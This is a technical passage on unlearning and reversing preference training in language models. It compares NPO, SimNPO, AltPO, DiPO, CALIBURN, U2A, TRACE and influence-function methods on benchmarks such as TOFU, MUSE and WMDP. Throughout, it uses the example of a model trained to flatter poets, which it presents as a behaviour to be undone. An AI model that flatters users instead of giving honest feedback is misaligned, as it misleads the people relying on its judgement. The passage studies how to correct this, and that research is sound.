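*Negative Preference Optimization* calls the result catastrophic collapse and demonstrates it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Under ascent, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero, while its forgetting improved briefly and then got worse. On the smallest task, ascent worked best after six gradient steps. Stopping early would help, but the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern. In one example, the model was asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, and the correct answer was Hina Ameen. After ascent, the model answered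 "narr narr narr", even though the update included a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on a retain set. NPO with the same retain loss produced a fluent sentence with a different name, Adeel Ahmed Riaz.

### DPO with the preferred answer missing

NPO comes from deleting half of the DPO loss. Let u be the unwanted answer and v the answer to prefer. The margin in the loss −log σ(m) is then β log[π(v)/π_ref(v)] − β log[π(u)/π_ref(u)], and if there is no v, the first term drops out. Let r stand for π(u)/π_ref(u), the probability of the unwanted answer relative to the reference model. Since σ(−β log r) equals 1/(1 + r^β), what remains is log(1 + r^β). NPO multiplies this by a constant:

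NPO loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Unlike the ascent loss, this one cannot go below zero. Its gradient is

[2r^β/(1 + r^β)] · ∇log π(u)

The gradient for ascent is ∇log π(u) alone, so the two methods push in the same direction and differ only in the weight multiplying that gradient. The reference is normally the model just before the update, so r and the weight both start at 1. NPO therefore begins exactly like ascent and slows down later.

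The table shows this for β = 0.1. For the step counts, we assume that a step with weight 1 always lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.1 nats, which matches our earlier assumption for margins.

| Fall in log-probability | r^β | NPO weight | Steps with ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 nats | 0.37 | 0.54 | 100 | 140 |
| 30 nats | 0.05 | 0.09 | 300 | 1,100 |
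| 60 nats | 0.002 | 0.005 | 600 | 20,400 |

Once a response's log-probability has fallen by 30 nats, NPO gives its gradient about a tenth of the original weight. A smaller β delays this decline, and as β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

The weight depends on the log-probability of the whole answer, so length matters a lot. A 300-token comment's log-probability falls by 30 nats when its tokens lose 0.1 nats each on average, which makes each token only about 10% less likely. A 10-token comment has to lose 3 nats per token, a twentyfold drop in probability, to reach the same weight. On a long piece of flattery, NPO at β = 0.1 would slow drastically while the model could still easily write something very similar.

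### Divergence speed and the TOFU results

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves the difference in speed for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The theorem assumes that the examples to forget are nearly unrelated to one another and that the model has at least as many parameters as examples to forget. The model's scores for these examples then move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The scores still never stop moving under NPO. The theorem covers only the examples to forget, so it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

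The evidence on those abilities comes from TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200, then trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (40, 200 or 400 questions). They compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the two models favour true answers over false variants. A value above 0.05 counts as success, because the difference between the models is then not statistically significant. A second score, model utility, combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

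When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO-based methods achieved a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that did so while largely preserving utility. With a heavier retain loss, it also exceeded 0.05 at 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55.

The retain loss accounts for much of this success. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares NPO with and without it. On the 10% task, utility was 0.55 with the retain loss and 0.07 without, compared with 0.62 before unlearning. On the 1% task, it was 0.58 with the retain loss and 0.56 without. The optimiser may explain part of the gap. The original experiments used AdamW, which largely compensates when all gradients shrink together. NPO's fading weight would then matter mostly when there is a retain loss, which has more influence on the updates as the push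 against the unwanted answers weakens.

NPO and the variants described below have been tested almost entirely on facts and stored texts, not on preferences. The formula for the weight and the danger of pushing without limit carry over to preferences, but the measure of success does not. In TOFU, the aim is for the model to stop giving the right name, so any plausible wrong name, such as Adeel Ahmed Riaz, will do. For the poem, it matters which comment replaces the flattering one.

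Choosing a retain set is also harder for preferences than for facts. In the TOFU experiments, a moderate retain loss improved both forgetting and utility, possibly because it preserved sentence patterns while NPO removed the facts. A retain set for the poem pairs would have to exclude flattering comments on essays and business plans, or it would reinforce the flattery the update is meant to reduce.

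### What SimNPO changes about the reference

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024; NeurIPS 2025) traces two of NPO's weaknesses to its reference model. One is that the weight on every answer starts close to 1, whether the answer needs a large update or a small one. NPO therefore behaves like gradient ascent in the early epochs and can do much of its damage then.

The other weakness is that the weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, not on how likely the answer still is. Suppose the model had memorised one answer and barely learned another, and both now have the same probability. The memorised answer has fallen further, so NPO pushes it less, even though it probably needs more unlearning. When Fan and colleagues divided the TOFU answers by how well the model had memorised them, forget quality on the strongly memorised ones was almost zero. Forget quality was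 also lower on the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81).

Simply removing the reference would turn NPO back into ascent. SimNPO, their replacement, uses the average log-probability per token instead. If the answer has n tokens and q is their geometric mean probability, the weight becomes

(2/n) · q^β/(1 + q^β)

The second factor falls as the tokens become unlikely, regardless of their starting probability. The effect is small unless β is larger than 0.1. At β = 2, for example, the factor drops from 0.45 at q = 0.9 to 0.01 at q = 0.1.

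On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99, with almost the same utility (0.58 for SimNPO and 0.57 for NPO). The gain was smaller on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. The model scored 63 on questions about the removed news before unlearning, 57 after NPO and 45 after SimNPO, while a retrained model scored 33.

Because SimNPO drops the reference, it gives the same push to two equally long flattering comments with the same q, even if the poem pairs made one much more likely and did not affect the other. This is acceptable for inversion, where the engineer wants flattery to be rare whatever its origin. It is a problem for removal, because the engineer needs to know how much of the flattery came from the pairs and the loss no longer contains that information.

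### NPO on the poem pair

In the poem example, most of the lean DPO added came from the frank comment falling from −63 to −71. NPO acts on the flattering comment, which is now at −58. The next table shows the value the flattering comment would have to reach under NPO for each target lean, assuming the frank one stays at −71.

| Aim | Target (flattering / frank) | Result with NPO (flattering / frank) | NPO weight at that point |
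|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −59 / −64 | −66 / −71 | 0.62 |
| Neutralization | −61 / −61 | −71 / −71 | 0.43 |
| Inversion | −66 / −60 | −77 / −71 | 0.26 |

Each row has the right lean, and so the right margin, but the frank comment's probability never recovers. After the inversion, the comment is 11 nats below its target, or about 60,000 times less likely than intended. Unlike NPO, pair flipping includes a term that directly raises the frank comment's probability. If flipping moved both answers by the same amount, it would reach the same lean at −67.5 and −61.5, close to the target, though the experiments on likelihood displacement showed that real updates don't split the change equally.

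Because of the squeezing effect, most of the probability that the flattering comment loses goes to text that was already likely. In a model that flatters poets, that text is probably another flattering comment, such as one that praises the rhythm instead of the imagery. The margin would fall as the engineer planned, but the model would still flatter poets.

The frank comment may even become less likely. If both comments open with "Your poem", lowering the probability of those words makes both comments less likely by the same factor and leaves the lean unchanged. If 5 of the 19 nats needed for the inversion came from shared opening words, the lean would move by only 14 nats.

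NPO's strength also doesn't depend on how the two answers rank. Flipping weakens as the margin reverses, whereas NPO weakens as the flattering comment becomes less likely, regardless of how likely the frank one is. If the preference for flattery had started at 40 nats, NPO would be down to a tenth of its force with 10 nats still to go. In the poem example, it continues at a quarter of its force after the inversion is complete.

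These drawbacks matter less when both answers in the pair are bad, because NPO can lower the probability of both. The engineer would still need another source for examples of good feedback.

### Adding answers to prefer

The most direct remedy is to put a preferred answer back into the loss. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that NPO gives the model no guidance on how to answer the affected questions. Their method, AltPO, prompts the same model to write plausible answers with different facts. It then trains the model with the DPO loss to prefer these alternatives to the original answer, and adds a retain loss. They used five alternatives per question.

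GPT-4o mini judged whether answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. On the 5% task, 83% of AltPO's answers passed, compared with 35% of NPO's. On the 10% task, AltPO scored 86% in the main comparison and 88% in a second set of tests, while NPO scored 20% and 52%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but AltPO was well ahead in both.

The second set of tests took the method apart on the 10% task:

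| Training on the forgotten questions | Forget quality | Sensible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives preferred to the original (AltPO) | 0.74 | 88% |
| Alternatives only, with no push against the original | below 0.001 | 95% |
| "I don't know" preferred to the original | 0.37 | 65% |
| Alternatives written by a model that never saw the facts | 0.71 | 94% |

Pair flipping already has the form of AltPO, with the rejected answer as the only alternative. For the poem pair, an engineer could replace that answer with several new comments that are frank and kind. This would help when the rejected comment is cruel, or so similar to the chosen one that flipping risks displacement. A model tuned to flatter may write more flattery, so the pre-DPO model or a different one might produce better comments. The last row suggests that this can work. Someone would also have to check the comments, since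 for a preference it isn't enough that the alternative differs from the original.

Training on alternatives alone failed to make models forget facts, but that failure may not carry over to preference pairs. The test for forgotten facts checks whether the model still favours the true answer over false ones, and training on new false answers didn't remove that tendency. With the poem, making the frank comments more likely directly reduces the model's lean towards flattery, so even this weaker update might neutralize it.

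### Changing the next-token distribution

Qin and colleagues' method, distribution preference optimization (DiPO), does not require writing alternative answers. It works on the model's next-token probabilities at each position of the unwanted answer. It selects the tokens with the highest scores, for example the top 5% of the vocabulary, and builds two altered distributions. One adds α times each selected token's score to that score, which strengthens the tokens that already score highest. The other subtracts the same amount, which weakens them. A DPO-style loss then moves the model towards the weakened distribution and away from the strengthened one. On the retain set, the two distributions swap roles.

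On the 10% TOFU task, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86 and a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 for NPO with a retain loss. When Qin and colleagues replaced DiPO's special treatment of the retain set with an ordinary retain loss, forget quality on this task fell to 0.00003. On the MUSE news articles, DiPO preserved more of the knowledge it was meant to keep than NPO did (51 compared with 41, from an original 54). But it removed little of the knowledge it was meant to remove, scoring 53 compared with 63 for the original model and 33 for a retrained one.

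The published forget-quality scores need some caution because results for the same baseline vary widely between papers. All the NPO runs below include a retain loss.

| Source | NPO, 5% task | Source's own method, 5% task | NPO, 10% task | Source's own method, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.99 (SimNPO) | – | – |
| Mekala and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.26 (AltPO) | 0.68 | 0.74 (AltPO) |
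| Qin and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.95 (DiPO) | 0.45 | 0.86 (DiPO) |

NPO's score on the 5% task ranges from 0.24 to 0.79, which is wider than the gap between NPO and the new method in any row. The papers tuned their settings separately, and Qin and colleagues report each method at its best epoch. A p-value is also a poor measure of the size of a difference. A value above 0.05 means the test did not detect a difference, and a higher value doesn't show that any remaining difference is proportionally smaller.

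DiPO could in principle be applied to any flattering comment, since it needs no second answer. Subtracting a fraction of the highest token scores brings those scores closer together without changing their order, if α is below 1. After "The imagery is", "stunning" would lose much of its lead over "uneven" but stay ahead. DiPO therefore looks better suited to weakening a preference than to reversing it, although nobody appears to have tried it on a preference.

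### Calibrating the push with current confidence

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, keep the single unwanted answer and replace the fixed reference. For each token with current probability p, CALIBURN uses 1 − p as the reference and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight on that token is then

β · p^β/[p^β + (1 − p)^β]

At β = 2, this weight is 1.98 for a token with 90% probability, 1 at 50% and 0.02 at 10%. The push is therefore strongest while the token is still likely and almost vanishes once it is rare.

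One of their experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 fields. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests. None of the methods in this table used a retain set.

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
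| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| NPO | 62.7% | 56.9% |
| SimNPO | 27.1% | 47.4% |
| CALIBURN | 28.4% | 51.4% |

Ascent reduced both scores to the level of random guessing, while NPO changed almost nothing. The training texts were up to 512 tokens long, and NPO fades early on long texts, which may partly explain why it had so little effect. CALIBURN removed nearly as much hazardous knowledge as SimNPO and lost less general knowledge, but its general knowledge score still fell substantially, by almost 7 points.

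In another test, Yang and colleagues used 132 short questions and answers to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's score for that knowledge fell from 40 to 0.7, while its MMLU score dropped by just over one point. With a fixed reference model in place of 1 − p, the knowledge score fell only to 21. When they scored whole answers instead of separate tokens, it fell only to 35.

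Working token by token may suit preferences better than this evidence alone suggests. The gradient of log p contains the factor 1 − p, so near-certain tokens such as "of" after "full" receive little push despite their high weight. At β = 2, the combined push on a token's score peaks at a probability of about 60%. At that point the model has a favourite word but also real alternatives, as is often the case when it chooses between "stunning" and "uneven". CALIBURN would push "stunning" down, but its loss, like NPO's, does not favour "uneven" over "gorgeous".

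## Which training pairs have to be reversed?

All of these updates require a known pair or answer. In the poem example, the engineer already knows which several hundred pairs taught flattery. More often, a developer knows only that the model praises bad poems, and any of tens of thousands of pairs might be responsible. Sorting the pairs by a new written policy finds those that break a rule, but a pair can teach flattery without breaking one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested that pairs rewarding deserved praise can do this. The developer can instead start from the unwanted behaviour and estimate how much each pair contributed to it.

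### Estimating the effect of one pair

The exact way to measure a pair's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the result with the original. Doing this for each of N pairs takes N + 1 training runs, including the original. The influence function, a tool from statistics, replaces the retraining with a calculation on the finished model.

Suppose training has minimised the average loss over all N pairs, so the gradient of this average is zero. Deleting a pair with loss ℓ subtracts ℓ/N from the average. The remaining loss has a gradient of −∇ℓ/N, so the old parameters no longer minimise it. Newton's method estimates the new minimum by dividing the gradient by the curvature, which gives

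change in parameters ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

H is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a gradient of the same size, deleting a pair moves the model much further in directions where the curvature is low than where it is high, because fewer other pairs constrain the model's behaviour there.

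For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. A common shortcut is to replace H with the same constant c in every direction. The change is then ∇ℓ/(Nc), which is one step of gradient ascent on the pair with learning rate 1/(Nc). A single ascent step is therefore an influence estimate that ignores how curvature differs between directions. It scales the gradient equally in all of them, including those where a small change sharply raises the loss on other pairs, which is one reason ascent can damage unrelated behaviour.

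To trace flattery, an engineer also needs a measure of it, F, such as the model's average lean towards flattering comments on 100 new poems. With H replaced by c, deleting a DPO pair should change F by about

−(β/Nc) · σ(−m) · ∇F · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

A large negative value means that deleting the pair should reduce flattery. The product of gradients is large when the pair pushed the model toward flattering poets, even if the pair doesn't mention poems or contain any flattery. Comparing gradients in a similar way can also help predict an update's side effects.

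The estimates assume that training reached a minimum, which DPO often fails to do, and that the deletion changes the model only slightly. They are therefore more useful for ranking pairs than for predicting the size of an effect.

### Well-learned pairs look harmless

The factor σ(−m), which makes gradient ascent start slowly, also causes this search to miss well-learned pairs. At a margin of 6, the factor is only 0.0025, so the pair's estimated influence is close to zero.

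Suppose one pair pushes the model directly towards flattery and has a margin of 6. Another pair, about essay structure, has a margin of 0 and pushes towards flattery only a hundredth as much. Their scores are proportional to 0.0025 and 0.005, so the essay pair ranks higher, although the first pair probably contributed far more to the flattery.

Using the true H would partly correct this, because a pair's contribution to the curvature also shrinks as its margin grows. Replacing H with a constant removes that correction. A simple fix is to drop the factor σ(−m) and compare only the directions. Another is to use TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities along the path the model took during training (*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, 2025). Early in DPO every margin is near 0, so σ(−m) is about 1/2 and each pair's gradient still counts.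 TracIn needs checkpoints saved during training.

### Redundant pairs each look unimportant

Suppose 200 pairs reward flattery about poems, 10 reward frankness, and all 210 affect the model along a single direction, so they share one margin. The earlier formula for mixed labels gives a margin of log(200/10), or about 3, once training converges. The table shows the effect of deleting some of the flattery pairs and retraining.

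| Flattery pairs deleted | Fall predicted by adding single estimates | Actual fall | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 190 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0 |

These estimates use the true curvature and are accurate for a single pair. But an engineer who reverses only pairs with an estimated effect above 0.01 would reverse none. Adding the estimates together is also inaccurate for large groups, because each deletion makes the remaining pairs more important.

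The Shapley value handles redundancy better. It averages a pair's effect over the different combinations of data it could join, including small ones with few of its duplicates. Identical pairs get equal shares of the group's whole effect. The exact calculation needs a result for every possible combination, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* is an attempt to make it practical for preference-tuned models. The paper also cites work in which changing the performance measure substantially changed the rankings, so an engineer should choose F carefully before looking for pairs to reverse.

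To save compute, one can cluster pairs whose gradients point in similar directions, then retrain once without each cluster. With 50,000 pairs in 100 clusters, this takes 100 extra training runs instead of 50,000.

An incomplete list of pairs matters less for a direct update than for retraining. If the engineer finds only 50 of the 200 flattery pairs, retraining without them lowers the margin from 3.00 to 2.71. Gradient ascent or flipping on the same 50 pairs can lower the shared margin as far as the engineer likes, because every step also moves the 150 pairs that the search missed, though real pairs overlap less than the ones in this example.

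### The truncated influence function

An influence score also depends on the examples used to measure the behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* while looking for pairs worth training on. They measured how well each training pair's gradient agreed with the average gradient of a validation set, replacing H with the identity matrix. Pairs with the highest scores are usually assumed to be the most valuable.

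They tested this on models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, using 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 validation pairs. After each epoch of DPO, they divided the training pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately. Low-scoring pairs made the model worse on held-out comparisons. High-scoring pairs raised the average margin on those comparisons, but the loss eventually rose because a few margins grew very large while many others shrank. Only the middle third steadily improved both the average margin and the loss.

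Human preferences vary, and no validation set represents them perfectly. The truncated influence function therefore keeps pairs whose scores fall between two thresholds, which corrects for relying too heavily on the validation set.

Even without H, scoring 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on one high-end GPU for the 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced most of this work with a proxy that took five minutes. It keeps pairs in the middle range on two measures, the pair's margin and the difference in its loss between the current model and a copy trained on the validation set. If training on the validation set also lowers the pair's loss, the gradients of the pair and the validation set probably agree.

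The main results come from this proxy. After training on the selected 64% of about 49,000 pairs, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters beat its version from before preference tuning in 84.0% of comparisons on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated answers. Training on all the pairs gave 77.6%, and training on only the discarded pairs gave 64.3%. The exact truncated function was tested only on a model with 410 million parameters, where it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 85.4%, about as much as the proxy did.

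These results show that influence scores contain useful information about preference pairs, but Zhang and colleagues used them to select training data, not to reverse what a model had learned. Their truncation doesn't solve the problem of well-learned pairs, because those pairs score near zero and the method keeps the middle range. To find flattery pairs, an engineer would replace the validation set with examples of flattery and look for high scores. Some of the top pairs might only match quirks of the chosen poems, but cutting off the top would also discard the pairs that contributed most to the flattery.

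The selected pairs also differed between models, though they overlapped more within a model family than across families. A list of harmful pairs traced in one model may therefore be a poor guide to another, even if both were trained on the same dataset.

### Explaining a bad answer by nearby comparisons

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single bad answer and searches for comparisons that resemble it in the reward model's internal representations. The method works on models tuned by RLHF with a separate reward model.

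The last layer of such a reward model usually computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that represent the prompt and answer. Each training comparison has a feature difference, which is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. If the bad answer's features equal a weighted average of these differences, its reward is the same weighted average of the reward differences. So comparisons that the reward model learned strongly can explain a high reward on an answer that nobody labelled.

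Many averages may fit, so the method gives priority to nearby comparisons. It first moves the bad answer's features to the closest point that some average of comparisons can equal. Then it adds comparisons, nearest first, until their average can equal that point.

In one example, a user with a job interview at a coffee shop wanted to look professional, and the model suggested leggings or jeans with a loose T-shirt. The search found a training pair about comfortable trousers whose chosen answer recommended leggings. That label may be reasonable for its own prompt, so reversing it could make the model's advice on casual clothes worse.

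Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the comparisons in two stages. They first apply gradient ascent to the reward model on the identified comparisons. They then train the language model to score highly under the altered reward model, but only on prompts that had received bad answers. On other prompts, a penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. This improves particular answers but does not produce the model that retraining without the comparisons would give.

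The experiments used 500 validation prompts for each task and models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. An open reward model classed 24 to 29% of the answers as unsatisfactory, using a threshold set from people's judgments of 50 answers. The search traced these unsatisfactory answers to roughly 840 to 1,070 comparisons, a little over 2% of the reward model's training data. On new test prompts, the full method raised win rates against the model from before RLHF by 4 to 13 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4. On the summarization task, the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 68.4% to 72.5% with the RLHF algorithm PPO and from 67.9% to 78.1% with another, ReMax.

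The penalty on the other prompts was essential. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the updated Llama 2 model to the original PPO version. The last column is calculated from the other two and the 24.2% share of unsatisfactory answers.

| Fine-tuning | Prompts with bad answers | All 500 prompts | Remaining prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 80.4% | 74.1% | about 72% |
| Without the penalty | 92.2% | 40.9% | about 25% |

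Liu and colleagues treat the improvement on prompts with bad answers as evidence that the search found the right comparisons. But the update also won about 72% of the time on prompts whose answers had been satisfactory, which suggests that some of the gain came from additional training in general. Repeating the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would show how much the search contributes.

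A clear advantage of the search over influence scores is that the distance between features does not shrink just because the reward model has learned a comparison well. But the search can still miss redundant comparisons. If one comparison matches the bad answer exactly, the search stops there and leaves 199 near-duplicates off the list.

### Comparisons can be unlearned from a policy

Liu and colleagues argue that a comparison can't be unlearned directly from the language model, or policy, because a comparison contains two answers and the policy produces one at a time. This is one reason they use two stages.

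DPO is a counterexample because the policy's own log-probabilities define the pair's margin and loss, so gradient ascent and pair flipping both update the policy directly. A model tuned only by DPO has no separate reward model to unlearn from.

The argument is stronger for a policy trained by PPO. The comparison helped train the reward model, and the policy then learned from rewards on its own answers. No training step raised the policy's margin on the stored pair, so gradient ascent on that pair does not reverse the steps that trained the policy.

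The engineer can calculate a margin even in this case. According to the derivation behind DPO, a perfectly optimised RLHF policy has a margin equal to the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. Real policies fall short of that optimum, and their probabilities for stored answers may be far from the theoretical values. Direct reversal is therefore possible but less well founded than after DPO, and working through the reward model is reasonable but not necessary.

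### Weighting unwanted answers in U2A

Feng and colleagues ask which unwanted answers are worth unlearning to improve a model. Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), gives each answer a weight and solves two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem makes the model less likely to give each answer, according to its weight, with a penalty for moving the parameters far from the original model. The outer problem adjusts the weights to raise the resulting model's reward, with a penalty for using many answers.

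For one answer x with weight ω, the estimated change in the expected reward J is

−(ω/2) ∇J · ∇log π(x)

The score is positive if making the answer more likely would lower the reward. It applies the same influence calculation to the unlearning problem. Its factor of one half comes from the penalty on moving the parameters, and the full algorithm also replaces the Hessian with a constant. U2A starts with the highest-scoring answers, often 1,024 or 2,048 of them. It then repeatedly updates the model, adds more answers and adjusts the weights.

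Unlearning only some of the unwanted answers worked better than unlearning all of them. Feng and colleagues compared 150 groups of unwanted answers and found that unlearning some groups lowered the reward. When they scored individual tokens, groups with many low-reward tokens were usually worth unlearning, while groups with fewer often were not. A bad answer may contain a clear explanation or a polite refusal alongside the harmful part, and unlearning the whole answer suppresses the good part too. The pattern appeared in SafeRLHF (harmful requests), UltraFeedback and HaluEval (hallucinated answers).

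The main experiments fine-tuned models on both good and bad answers, then tried to undo the effect of the bad ones. The table shows results on SafeRLHF for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The third column gives one of the paper's four measures of harmful output. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent output.

| Update | Reward (higher is better) | Harmful output (lower is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
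|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19.8 | 84.8% | 7.6 |
| Retraining without the forget set | −17.9 | 74.0% | 10.4 |
| Ascent on all unwanted answers | −18.0 | 82.9% | 20.4 |
| Ascent with U2A | −7.6 | 16.2% | 17.9 |
| NPO on all unwanted answers | −18.0 | 86.0% | 11.2 |
| NPO with U2A | −13.8 | 69.8% | 20.2 |

U2A greatly improved ascent by the first two measures, but perplexity was still more than twice the original model's. On Llama 2, ascent with U2A reduced the same measure of harmful output from 83.7% to 11.2% and raised perplexity from 8.5 to 11.0. NPO with U2A barely changed that model, leaving harmful output at 83.1%.

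On UltraFeedback, the comparison with DPO was closer. Feng and colleagues measured win rates with a correction for answer length.

| Model | Original | DPO | Ascent with U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 11.9% | 16.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10.6% | 25.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 8.0% | 14.5% | 15.0% |

Here, a score for how closely answers matched their prompts fell from 0.733 to 0.708 for Llama 2, rose from 0.726 to 0.745 for Llama 3.1, and hardly changed for Qwen2.5. Neither this score nor perplexity measures whether a model can still do arithmetic or answer factual questions, so the evidence on utility is limited.

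Feng and colleagues conclude that retraining is not the best way to improve alignment, because U2A did better. That is reasonable for their aim, but for removal the target is the retrained model's reward of −17.9, and U2A's −7.6 overshoots it by a lot. Their models also learned the bad texts by imitation, not from labelled pairs. Applied to the poem pairs, U2A would select which flattering comments to train against and how strongly, but it would not use the frank comments in the same pairs.

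## Does reversal work on preference-tuned models, and what does it cost in general capability?

U2A improved models that had learned bad texts by imitation, which leaves open whether a small update can reverse what a model learned from labelled pairs. The most direct evidence comes from TRACE, Sen Sharma and colleagues' method for sorting old pairs under a new policy. They tested it on DPO-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), with up to 20,000 pairs. Models updated with TRACE followed the target policy more often than models updated with U2A, but less often than models retrained on corrected labels. Scores on exam questions and arithmetic barely changed, but those on a common-sense test fell by 3 to 4 points.

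### Sorting old pairs under a new policy

TRACE needs the original preference pairs and a written policy. The code repository for its conference version (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to judge whether each answer in a pair complies with the policy. The two verdicts determine what happens to the pair.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Group | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates | Complies | Invert | Flip the pair |
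| Violates | Violates | Punish | Make both answers less likely |
| Complies | Violates | Retain | Keep the model close to its current behaviour |
| Complies | Complies | Retain | Keep the model close to its current behaviour |

Under a policy against empty praise, a pair with one flattering and one frank comment goes into the invert group, and a pair with one flattering and one cruel comment goes into the punish group.

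TRACE puts pairs with two acceptable answers in the retain group because, as Sen Sharma and colleagues explain in their conference slides, these pairs contain no new preference signal. They still contain the old signal, so if a company wanted no preference between flattering and frank comments and wrote a policy that allows both, TRACE would keep the existing preference for flattery. The method therefore suits reversing a preference but not neutralizing it. It also doesn't aim to remove what the model learned from the pairs, because its target comes from a policy rather than from a model that never saw them.

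### A loss for each group

For the invert group, TRACE uses the pair-flipping loss with the tuned model as the reference. The margin starts at 0 and the weight at 0.5, and the weight shrinks as training proceeds. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this loss IPO, but their final algorithm defines it with DPO's formula. IPO is a different loss that would stop moving the margin once it reached a fixed target, whereas a flipped DPO loss keeps moving it by smaller and smaller amounts.

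For the punish group, the loss adds two NPO terms:

log(1 + r₁^β) + log(1 + r₂^β)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers relative to the tuned model. Each term shrinks separately as its answer becomes less likely. If both answers lose 20 nats of log-probability, the margin between them doesn't change, although each becomes about 500 million times less likely. In the first version of the paper, the formula for this loss lowered the probability of both answers, but the algorithm lowered only that of the chosen one. The final algorithm lowers both.

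The punish loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so TRACE has an optional step in which a language model writes a third answer that complies with the policy. TRACE then trains the model to prefer this correction to the old chosen answer, much as AltPO does with its alternatives. This loss doesn't include the old rejected answer, so training would not directly change the probability of the cruel comment on the poem. That is acceptable if the comment is already very unlikely, which an engineer can check.

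Written corrections can also introduce new quirks. In one published example, a user asks how to break into a university's grading system. The updated model refuses and offers lawful ways to study security, but it labels its paragraphs "Transparency (R1)" and "Source attribution (R4)", which are clause numbers from the new policy. In another, an answer about civil disobedience adds "(S15)" after mentioning disruption of public order. These labels mean nothing to users, who have never seen the policy. They probably came from the corrections, which no person had checked.

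### Giving some pairs more weight

TRACE weights the conflicting pairs by how much each should help the model follow the policy. For pair i, the weight is

wᵢ = g_J · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss, and g_J is the gradient of the DPO loss on a small "gold" batch labelled under the new policy. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the pair's loss also lowers the loss on the gold batch. This is an influence estimate with the Hessian replaced by a constant. Such estimates can make well-learned pairs look harmless. TRACE avoids this by measuring margins against the tuned model, so every margin m is 0 when it computes the weights, and the factor σ(−m) is 1/2 for every pair.

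The repository's example run uses a gold batch of 100 pairs. A third are pairs from the retain group in their original order, and another third are flipped pairs from the invert group. The rest use prompts from the punish group, with the "better" answer chosen at random from all the compliant answers in the data, so the preferred answer to a request for comments on a poem could be a paragraph about tax. Such a pair can show what compliant text looks like in general, but not what a good comment on the poem would be.

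In the first version, the formula weighted only the punish group, and the weights could be negative. Minimising a loss with a negative weight increases the loss, so the update would have made some unwanted answers more likely. The final algorithm weights both groups and sets negative weights to zero.

### Turning a model back

One of the two datasets was PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of comparisons that covers 19 kinds of harm. The other was SynthValueBench, which Sen Sharma and colleagues built to know the effect of every policy change. They took 30,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and, for each, had GPT-4o write one answer that followed an old policy and one that broke it. The new policy kept the same rules on financial crime and copyright. It tightened the rule on medical advice, so that the model also had to refuse to discuss alternative medicine. It reversed the rule against personal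 attacks, so that the model had to give sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user asked for it. This resembles the change from flattering to frank comments on poems.

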